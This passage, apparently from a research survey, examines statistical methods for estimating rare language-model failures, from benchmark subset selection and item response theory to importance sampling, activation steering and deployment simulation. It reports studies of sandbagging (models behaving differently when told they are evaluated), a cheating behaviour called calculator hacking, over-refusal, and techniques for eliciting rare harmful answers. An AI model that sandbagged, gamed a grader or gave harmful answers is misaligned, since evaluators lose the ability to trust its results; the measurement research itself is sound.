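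The most obvious problem is that these methods' errors are much larger than the rate of a rare failure. With 100 items, gp-IRT estimated MMLU scores to within about 2 points on average, and SparseEval to within 0.8. Those are good results for a model with 70% accuracy, but an error of 2 points is 20 times a failure rate of 0.1%. Even a low average error would be weak evidence that a method can measure rare failures. For models with 99.9% accuracy, a method that always reported 100% without running any questions would be off by only 0.1 points.

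**Clustering** groups items that hardly any source model fails with items that none of them fail. Suppose 30 source models have answered 1,000 items. All of them pass 900 items, exactly one model fails each of another 20, and the models are divided on the remaining 80. The column for an item that one model fails differs from an all-pass column in one place, while the columns for two divided items may differ in ten or more. With only ten anchors, a clustering algorithm minimizes total distance by placing nearly all of them among the divided items. A single anchor, probably an item that every source model passes, then represents the other 920 items.

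If the target passes this anchor, the weighted score counts all 920 items as passes, including any that the target would have failed. If it fails the anchor, the score drops by 92 points, so neither result can change the score by just 0.1 points. Vivek and colleagues use confidence instead of right and wrong answers, which helps somewhat because models that all pass an item can still differ in confidence. But high confidence on an anchor still leads the method to predict success on the rest of the anchor's group.

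Regression can ignore a failure even when the tester observes it. Ridge regression gives a weight of exactly zero to any item that every source model passes, because the item would add the same amount to each source model's prediction, and the constant $w_0$ can add that amount without a penalty. If the target then fails the item, its estimated score doesn't change. Selection by mutual information would leave the item out, because scores that don't vary have no mutual information with anything.

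**Adaptive testing** is designed to avoid these items. An item that a model passes 99.9% of the time has about 1/250 of the Fisher information of an equally discriminating item that it passes 50% of the time. The software therefore chooses harder items, and the test may include none that the model almost always gets right. Two models could give identical answers on such a test even if one fails easy questions once in 1,000 times and the other once in 100,000.

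Item response theory predicts a failure rate for the easy items that a test skips, but the prediction depends on the far end of a curve that the software fitted mainly to results near the middle. The table shows how much the choice of curve changes the prediction. The last row uses the bell-curve version of the model, which some psychometricians prefer to the logistic one. With the scaling used here, the two curves never differ by more than 1 percentage point.

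| Curve | Chance of success, ability 1 unit above difficulty | Chance of failure, ability 7 units above difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, discrimination 0.8 | 69% | 0.37% |
| Logistic, discrimination 1 | 73% | 0.09% |
| Logistic, discrimination 1.2 | 77% | 0.02% |
| Bell curve, scaled to match discrimination 1 | 72% | 0.002% |

An error of 0.2 in an item's discrimination, which is small for a fit to a few hundred models, changes the predicted failure rate fourfold. Replacing the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve changes it almost fiftyfold, even though it would take thousands of answers to tell the two curves apart in their middle range. An estimator like p-IRT adds up these predictions over all the untested items, so on a saturated benchmark its estimated failure rate comes largely from the assumed shape of the curve.

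The usual curves also assume that failures on an item disappear as ability rises. A strong model may still misread an easy question now and then for reasons unrelated to ability. To allow for this, the model needs a slip parameter $s$:

$$p = \frac{1-s}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

With $s = 0.001$, even a model of unlimited ability fails 0.1% of the time.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested a version with both guessing and slips on eight safety benchmarks, and it never fitted well enough to justify the extra parameters. This is weak evidence that language models do not slip. On each benchmark, about 170 language models answered each item once, so a slip rate of 0.1% would produce only 0.17 slips per item on average. The fitting procedure also failed on several benchmarks. It found a worse fit for this version than for a simpler one, which should be impossible because the simpler version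 is a special case of it.

**Sampling with known probabilities** keeps the estimate right on average over many repetitions, but when failures are rare, almost every individual estimate can be far too low or far too high. Suppose a model fails only 12 items on a benchmark of 12,032, the size of MMLU-Pro, and past results marked all 12 as certain passes. A tester makes 1,200 draws and, as in Factorized Active Querying, spreads 5% of the probability evenly across all items and concentrates the rest on items that look uncertain. The tester then has a 94% chance of drawing none of the 12 failures, which gives an estimated failure rate of zero. If the tester does draw one, it counts as 20 failures because of its weight, and the estimate rises to 1.7%, when the true rate is 0.1%.

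The confidence interval fails for the same reason. Wu and colleagues prove their guarantee for large samples, and a sample with no failures does not count as large for this purpose, however many passes it contains. Unequal sampling helps with rare failures only if the tester has a good idea of which questions the model will fail.

### Label errors

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also hide failures. If 2% of GSM8K's answer key were wrong, a model that always answered correctly would appear to make 26 mistakes. A real failure rate of 0.1% would add about one more.

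Vendrow and colleagues checked samples from fifteen popular benchmarks, most of which tested maths, logic or reading. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. In one GSM8K problem, for example, the number of cattle stalls is given first as ten and later as twenty. In a problem from SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, there are 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags there are, but the answer in the key was 2.

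The team removed 26 of the 300 sampled GSM8K questions and corrected the answer to one more, or 9% in total, although the paper's introduction says 5%. The true number may be higher, because the method misses a faulty question if all the models give the answer in the key.

The team then compared 24 models, all available by early 2025, on the original and cleaned samples:

| Sample | Original questions | Questions after cleaning | Average mistakes per model, original | Average mistakes per model, cleaned | Share of mistakes due to the benchmark |
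|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 300 | 273 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 274 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |

About half of the apparent mistakes on GSM8K were therefore real. Even OpenAI's o1, at its high setting, failed two of the 274 cleaned questions, a rate of 0.7%. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.6%. Cleaning a benchmark removes false failures, but it does not make the sample large enough to measure rare real ones.

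A real failure can be rare across a benchmark but common within a narrow class of questions. An older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that 4,422 pupils need exactly 737 six-seat buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Three other models almost always chose the first of two events when asked which happened second.

Faulty questions also interfere with selection. When a benchmark is nearly saturated, few sound questions still divide the models, so a method that keeps the questions models disagree on most will tend to keep faulty ones. Hofmann and colleagues found that adaptive testing avoided mislabelled MMLU questions, but MMLU still had plenty of sound questions that divided the models.

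Newer and harder benchmarks also contain errors. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of the problems and has 338 problems in its full set. If one of those is still wrong, a perfect model loses 0.3 percentage points, three times the effect of a 0.1% failure rate. Epoch AI has also begun to review other benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that of eight recent reviews, one verified the benchmark, three found it flawed and four lacked the information for a verdict.

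### What the methods were built to do

The papers do not present these methods as ways to measure rare failures. Vivek and colleagues state that they do not aim to replace large benchmarks. They intend anchor points to give developers feedback from a small number of questions while they work on models and prompts. Kim and colleagues describe subset selection and adaptive testing as tools for measuring general capability on benchmarks that are not saturated.

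Adaptive testing can delay saturation. As models improve, it can keep measuring differences in ability by giving them harder items, if the bank has any. The medical test by Zheng and colleagues ran out of harder items for o1, which passed 90% of the test's questions. Adding harder questions would have solved that problem, but it would not have shown how often o1 fails easy ones.

A stronger argument for IRT is that it can separate models whose ordinary scores are bunched near the top. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses to more than 95% of the 1,000 prompts in Anthropic Red Team, a set of adversarial conversations written by people. The IRT ability estimates for those 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, so models with scores of 95.7% and 99.9% could be almost five units apart.

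Much of this separation comes from the scale. The logit transform alone would put scores of 95.7% and 99.9% 3.8 units apart. In 1,000 prompts, those scores mean 43 unsafe responses and one, so a count of failures already distinguishes the two models. For the safest models, the count is too small to estimate the failure rate precisely. One unsafe response in 1,000 random prompts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.6%, and spreading the models out along an ability scale doesn't add failures from which to estimate it.

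### Item response theory on safety benchmarks

Rare failures matter most in safety, and two 2026 studies have applied item response theory to safety benchmarks. Both check whether a short test can reproduce the results of a full benchmark, and one also looks at what the benchmarks measure and how to audit individual models.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* applied the adaptive method from Fluid Benchmarking to six benchmarks. For each benchmark, it held out ten models at a time and looked for the smallest test whose ranking of those models had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking. The table compares adaptive testing with random items. Adaptive testing never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so that row shows the largest size tried.

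| Benchmark | All items | Items run | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random | Models with more than 95% safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0 of 82 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 67 of 77 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 19 of 77 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 | Some |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0 of 29 |
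| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0 of 29 |

The headline 99.9% reduction in test questions comes from AIR-Bench, where six prompts were enough. But no model there gave safe responses to more than 95% of the prompts, so unsafe responses were common and models were easy to rank. Six prompts give little information about a failure rate. A model that responds unsafely to 39% of prompts would still respond safely to all six randomly chosen prompts 5% of the time.

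WMDP's questions test biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and the study counts a wrong answer as the safe response. A high "safety" score therefore means that the model lacks this knowledge, not that it reliably refuses to share it.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* asked what such benchmarks have in common. It fitted a separate item response model to each of its eight benchmarks and then looked for patterns in the estimated abilities. Three factors explained 77% of the variation:

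- Refusal strictness is the tendency to refuse requests. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also did so on SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. They also refused more harmless requests on OR-Bench-Hard, which gave correlations of about −0.7 with the other two.
- Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- Contextual harm links AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with a benchmark of health questions.

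High ability on HarmBench therefore partly reflects a general readiness to refuse. Averaging such benchmarks can also cancel out what they measure. For the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the ranking with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that a high score meant strictness on all three, raised the correlation to 0.96.

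Adaptive tests of about ten items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with errors 18% to 34% lower than ten random items. With 50 items, random sampling matched or beat adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks. A fixed 25-item test of refusal strictness had a root mean squared error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.2 for random items. That is precise enough to detect when a new round of training has made a model much more willing to help with harmful requests, but the error is 47 times as large as a failure rate of 0.1%, so the test can't detect failures that rare.

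The study also used the fitted model to look for sandbagging, which means behaving differently in a test than in ordinary use. The team told models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on some. Person-fit statistics detected at least 80% of the cases in which a model was cautious only on some items, while also flagging 10% of ordinary models. They detected only 35% of the cases in which a model was cautious throughout, but comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught most of the rest. These checks help show whether a test result is genuine, but they do not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use.

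The data could not have been used to measure rare failures anyway. The team collected one response per prompt at zero temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely words. A prompt that leads to a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries would look the same as one that never does. When the team repeated the collection, a typical model's result changed on 2.8% of the items in Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, and on 25% of those in TruthfulQA, where the automatic scoring is more sensitive to small changes in wording. The study used 802 items from Do-Not-Answer, so a failure rate of 0.1% there would amount to less than one item.

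## Estimating rare failure rates by searching for where models fail

Subset selection picks a few items to represent a fixed list. Measuring rare failures instead requires far more questions than a benchmark contains, and a search for the unusual ones that the model gets wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore replace the list with templates that can each produce about 100,000 versions of one maths problem, and search for the versions that cause failures. Because this search oversamples failures, they use importance weighting to correct the estimated failure rate.

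### One problem in 100,000 versions

Each template is a GSM8K problem with its names, objects and numbers turned into parameters. In one, a woman makes a drink from teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in a given ratio, and the question is how much sugar she used. With 3 names, 3 drinks, 15 values for each side of the ratio and 50 for the total, there are 3 × 3 × 15 × 15 × 50 = 101,250 versions. A formula computes the correct answer to each version, so nobody has to write the answers by hand.

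The team used nine templates and three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In each test, the model answers the same version $K$ times, and its most common answer is the one graded. This filters out occasional mistakes. With $K = 16$, a model that gets a version wrong 10% of the time almost never fails the test, while one that gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time usually does.

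The remaining failures are heavily clustered. In a problem about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7, one of 31 possible values. The model would work out 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In the sugar problem, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the water side of the ratio was 1, often because the model needlessly converted cups into teaspoons. If failures were spread evenly, those shares would be about 3% and 7%.

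Kim and colleagues also report how far the distribution of failures over a parameter's values is from an even spread, as a distance that ranges from 0 for no clustering to nearly 1. This measure overstates clustering when there are few failures. For example, twenty failures scattered at random over a parameter with 50 values would have a distance of about 0.67. The large shares of failures at single values are better evidence of clustering.

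### The cross-entropy method

To find the clusters without running every version, Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, a technique from the 1990s for estimating the chance of rare events. At first, every value of a parameter is equally likely to be drawn. The tester then repeats these steps ten times:

1. Draw a batch of versions with the current probabilities and run the model on them.
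2. Keep only the versions that the model failed. If there are none, leave the probabilities unchanged and draw another batch.
3. Give each failure a weight $w$, equal to the version's original probability divided by its current one.
4. Work out each parameter value's share of the weighted failures.
5. Move the probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.

For a value $v$ with current probability $q(v)$, the last two steps amount to

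$$q_{\text{new}}(v) = 0.9\,q(v) + 0.1\,\frac{\sum_{\text{failures with } v} w}{\sum_{\text{all failures}} w}.$$

The small steps keep a few chance failures from having too much influence on the search. After the last round, the tester mixes the learned probabilities with a 10%, 30% or 50% share of the uniform ones, so that no version becomes almost impossible to draw. To estimate the failure rate, the tester draws a final sample, adds up the weights of the failures in it and divides by the sample size.

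Suppose a template has one parameter with ten equally likely values. A model fails 1% of the time when the value is 7 and 0.01% of the time otherwise, so its overall failure rate is 0.109%. The first batch of 10,000 draws might contain ten failures with the value 7 and one with the value 3. The value 7 then accounts for 91% of the failures, and the probability of drawing it rises from 10% to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 91%, or about 18%.

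In the second batch, about 1,800 draws have the value 7, and 18 of them fail. Each of these failures has a weight of 10/18, or 0.56. A failure at a value whose probability has fallen to 9% has a weight of 10/9, or 1.11. If there is one such failure, the 7s' weighted share of failures is 90%. Without the weights, their share would be inflated to 95% because 7s were drawn more often.

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
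|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of drawing a 7 | 10% | 18% | 25% | 43% | 63% |

After mixing in 10% of the uniform distribution, the chance of drawing a 7 is 58%. In a final sample of 100,000, the tester expects about 580 failures with the value 7, each with a weight of 0.17, and four others, each with a weight of about 2.1. The weighted total gives a failure rate of 0.109% on average, with a standard error of 0.006 percentage points. Uniform sampling would need three times as many draws for the same precision. The four scattered failures cause about half of the remaining variance, so the method saves more draws when failures are more clustered.

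### Large savings in a few cases

Kim and colleagues measure the saving as the number of uniform tests needed for a 99% confidence interval as narrow as their method's, divided by the number of tests their method needed. The table gives some of their results with a 10% uniform share, listed within each cell in order of increasing $K$.

| Model and problem | Answers per vote | Failure rate | Saving |
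|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 4 / 8 / 16 | 0.87% / 0.13% / 0.095% | 1.1 / 2.8 / 156 |
| Qwen, length of a fish | 4 / 8 / 16 | 0.15% / 0.090% / 0.061% | 3.7 / 6.5 / 16 |
| Qwen, sugar and water | 4 / 8 / 16 | 0.30% / 0.074% / 0.020% | 2.2 / 3.7 / 6.9 |
| gpt-oss, objects on trays | 8 / 16 / 24 | 0.35% / 0.16% / 0.11% | 4.4 / 4.4 / 4.6 |
| Gemini, popcorn | 4 / 8 / 16 | 5.5% / 3.4% / 2.6% | 1.1 / 1.0 / 1.0 |

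At the largest $K$ for each model, 17 pairs of model and template had failures to measure. The median saving was 4.6 times, and all but one were between 1 and 17 times. The exception was 156 times, which fell to about 84 with a larger uniform share. It came from a single multiplication, 35 × 43, which appears in one of every 540 versions of the harvest problem. If nearly all of Gemini's failures occur there, its vote on that multiplication is wrong about half the time.

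The savings generally grew with $K$, because voting removes scattered errors and leaves the clustered ones. The study counts a vote of 16 answers as one test, but the model still has to generate all 16, so voting doesn't reduce the computation needed. The measured failure rates also apply only to a system that takes such votes. On the harvest problem, Gemini failed nine times as often with 4 answers per vote as with 16, and a user who gets a single answer may see even more failures.

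The savings are also somewhat optimistic because the team compared many batch and sample sizes, kept those whose intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time, and reported the best. A tester with a new model could not know the best sizes in advance. The team also assumed that the final estimate can reuse the draws from the search. Counting the two sets of draws separately would at most halve the savings.

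### How close the results come to five nines

Five nines means a failure rate of 0.001%. Kim and colleagues measured failure rates from 0.017%, for gpt-oss on the fish problem with 24 answers per vote, to 12.5%. Of the 17 rates at the largest $K$, seven were below 0.1%, which is between three and four nines, and four were ordinary error rates above 1%.

Within that range, it separated models that a benchmark would show as tied. The failure rates given earlier for gpt-oss (0.0254%) and Qwen (0.0614%) come from the fish problem with 16 answers per vote. Gemini's rate there was 0.0328%, and the three confidence intervals did not overlap. But the order depends on the problem, so one template can't establish which model is more reliable at school maths. On the tray problem, gpt-oss failed 0.16% of the time and the other two models never failed.

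Nine of the 27 pairs had no failures, and Qwen had none on the tray problem with 8 or more answers per vote. The team left these cases out when calculating the savings and gave an upper limit of 0.00053% on their failure rate, which would meet the five-nines standard. That limit assumes a million independent tests, but the draws came from stored answers to about 100,000 versions. With 100,000 independent tests and no failures, the limit would be 0.0053%. In most cases, the stored answers allow more than one vote per version, so the limit the data support is probably between the two.

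The search also needs a first failure to start from. At a true rate of 0.001%, ten batches of 10,000 draws have a 37% chance of containing none, and a version that the model nearly fails doesn't help guide the search because each test is marked only as a pass or a failure. Estimating a failure rate this low would take bigger batches or some measure of how close the model came to failing.

The savings were measured in a simulation. Collecting fresh answers for every run would have been too expensive, so the team stored 16 to 40 answers per version and sampled from those with replacement. This required running the models on nearly the whole input space many times beforehand. The method should be most useful when the input space is too large or the model too expensive for this, but the study tested neither case. It also covered only small models and school maths. The search gives no advantage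 when failures are spread out, as with Gemini on the popcorn problem.

### Prompts that pass at first

A language model can also fail only rarely on a single prompt. It usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request 99 times out of 100 and comply once. At that rate, running the prompt five times has a 95% chance of showing no failures. Running it 150 times raises the chance of seeing at least one failure to 78%.

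In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran two small models on the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench, first with 5 answers per prompt and then with 150 new answers per prompt.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that passed the first 5 tests | 4,923 | 5,610 |
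| Of those, prompts that later failed | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The short test estimated the overall failure rate well because it already contained more than 28,000 answers. It was much worse at finding which prompts could lead to failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, an earlier paper by Keita Broadwater, found that 81.7% of prompt and model pairs had no failures in three answers. Those answers were generated at temperature zero, where repeated answers are nearly identical, so three answers provided little more information than one.

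Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the results of the short test, using each prompt's wording and a numerical representation of its meaning. The classifier ranked the passing prompts by predicted risk of failure. To avoid testing it on near-copies of its training data, they scored each prompt with a version trained only on prompts with other intents.

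Testing the tenth of prompts that the classifier rated riskiest more deeply found 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random tenth. Ranking prompts without a classifier, by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed, would have found about 24% and 17%. Both methods missed most hidden failures, and the failure rate within the chosen tenth doesn't estimate the rate for the whole benchmark.

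Some of the hidden failures may also be marking errors. An automated judge labelled the answers. A human checked 200 of them and disagreed with about a fifth of the judge's failure labels. One false alarm among 150 answers is enough to make a safe prompt look unsafe.

### Making a rare answer more likely

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, repeated each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Judge errors matter even more at this scale, because a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once even if the model always answered safely. Olmo-3's 17.9% suggests that the judge made such errors less often, at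 least on that model's answers.

The team avoids so many repetitions by applying importance weighting to the answers instead of the questions. It makes an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, then samples answers from the copy. Each answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy gives a certain harmful answer once in 50 tries and the original once in 50,000, each occurrence counts as 0.001. Blending the two models, or switching back to the original model after the first few words, keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

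This matched the estimates from plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Estimating rates near 0.01% took about 500 answers, but comparison with plain repetition is a weak check at that level, since 10,000 plain answers would contain only about one failure. Small, harmless changes in a request's wording could also change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate rate for one wording may be little help in predicting the rate for another.

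Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further by training the copy's weights to make the rare event more likely. One training signal rewards getting closer to the event, so the search can start without any examples of it. The need for such examples limits the cross-entropy method at very low rates. A second signal keeps the copy close enough to the original model for the importance weights to stay stable.

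They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they could estimate independently. In the easiest setting to verify, where the event was a particular token appearing, it was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, counting training. The estimates were still imprecise, with 95% falling within about a factor of 16 of the truth when each used 128 answers. They used GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, both far smaller than current frontier models.

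*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a copy of the model. The tester pauses the original model partway through its answers and continues more often from the beginnings that look likely to lead to failures. Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look dangerous. The tester draws 50 continuations from those two and 50 from the other 98. Each continuation from the dangerous pair has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004, so five failures among them would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The estimate is unbiased even if the method misjudges which beginnings are dangerous, though a poor guess makes it noisier.

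All three methods need access to the model's internals, so an outside tester can't use them on a closed model. They also estimate the failure rate for one prompt at a time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) instead estimates how often randomly drawn inputs make a model choose a particular next token, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Searching directly for such inputs often finds none, which gives an estimate of zero.

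Their alternative works on the model's internal activations and breaks the event into easier stages. If each of five stages has a 10% chance given the one before, the whole event has a chance of one in 100,000. No method was best overall in tests on models with one to four layers. The staged method was often more accurate when errors in both directions counted equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized more heavily. Penalizing underestimates more heavily may make more sense for a safety audit.

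### Extrapolating to more queries than anyone tested

Another approach is to predict failures beyond the test from the pattern within it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each query the probability $p$ that it produces a certain harmful answer, even if the answer never appears. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, they assume that

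$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

for large $n$, where $C$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect such a pattern in many cases.

Suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The value of $-\ln Q$ has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third, and the formula says that it will fall by a third with every further tenfold increase:

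| One query in | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has a failure probability of at least | 0.1% | 1% | 4.6% (forecast) | 13% (forecast) |

In tests on dangerous chemical and biological questions, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but some missed by far more, which raised the average error to about a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

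These tests extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the data. Most of them also tracked the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same harmful advice. The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt, and a new kind of attack is not in the tail of the old distribution.

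### Which inputs the rate refers to

A failure rate depends on the mix of inputs. Uniformly drawn school problems or harmful requests give a well-defined rate, but not the one ordinary users will see. To estimate the rate users will see, OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the model's last reply and has the new model write another. An automated grader then counts misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. OpenAI has begun using it in its safety reviews, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

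The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for a kind of cheating the team calls calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2. Most of the largest errors appear to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as mismatched sampling software or unrealistic tools, rather than from changes in what users asked. Overall, the forecasts did no better in the planned statistical test than assuming each rate would match the previous model's, though they did better on most of the behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

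This is close to plain random sampling, so it needs a huge number of conversations. The team set its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or three cases per 100,000. Targeted searches can find rarer problems among realistic inputs, but they don't measure how often those problems occur. Rahn, Qi and colleagues search for categories of ordinary requests that often lead to bad answers in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (2026). They found, for instance, that a question about future technology was far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy if it was in Chinese and asked for a list. To turn that into a failure rate, a developer would also need to know how often users send such requests.
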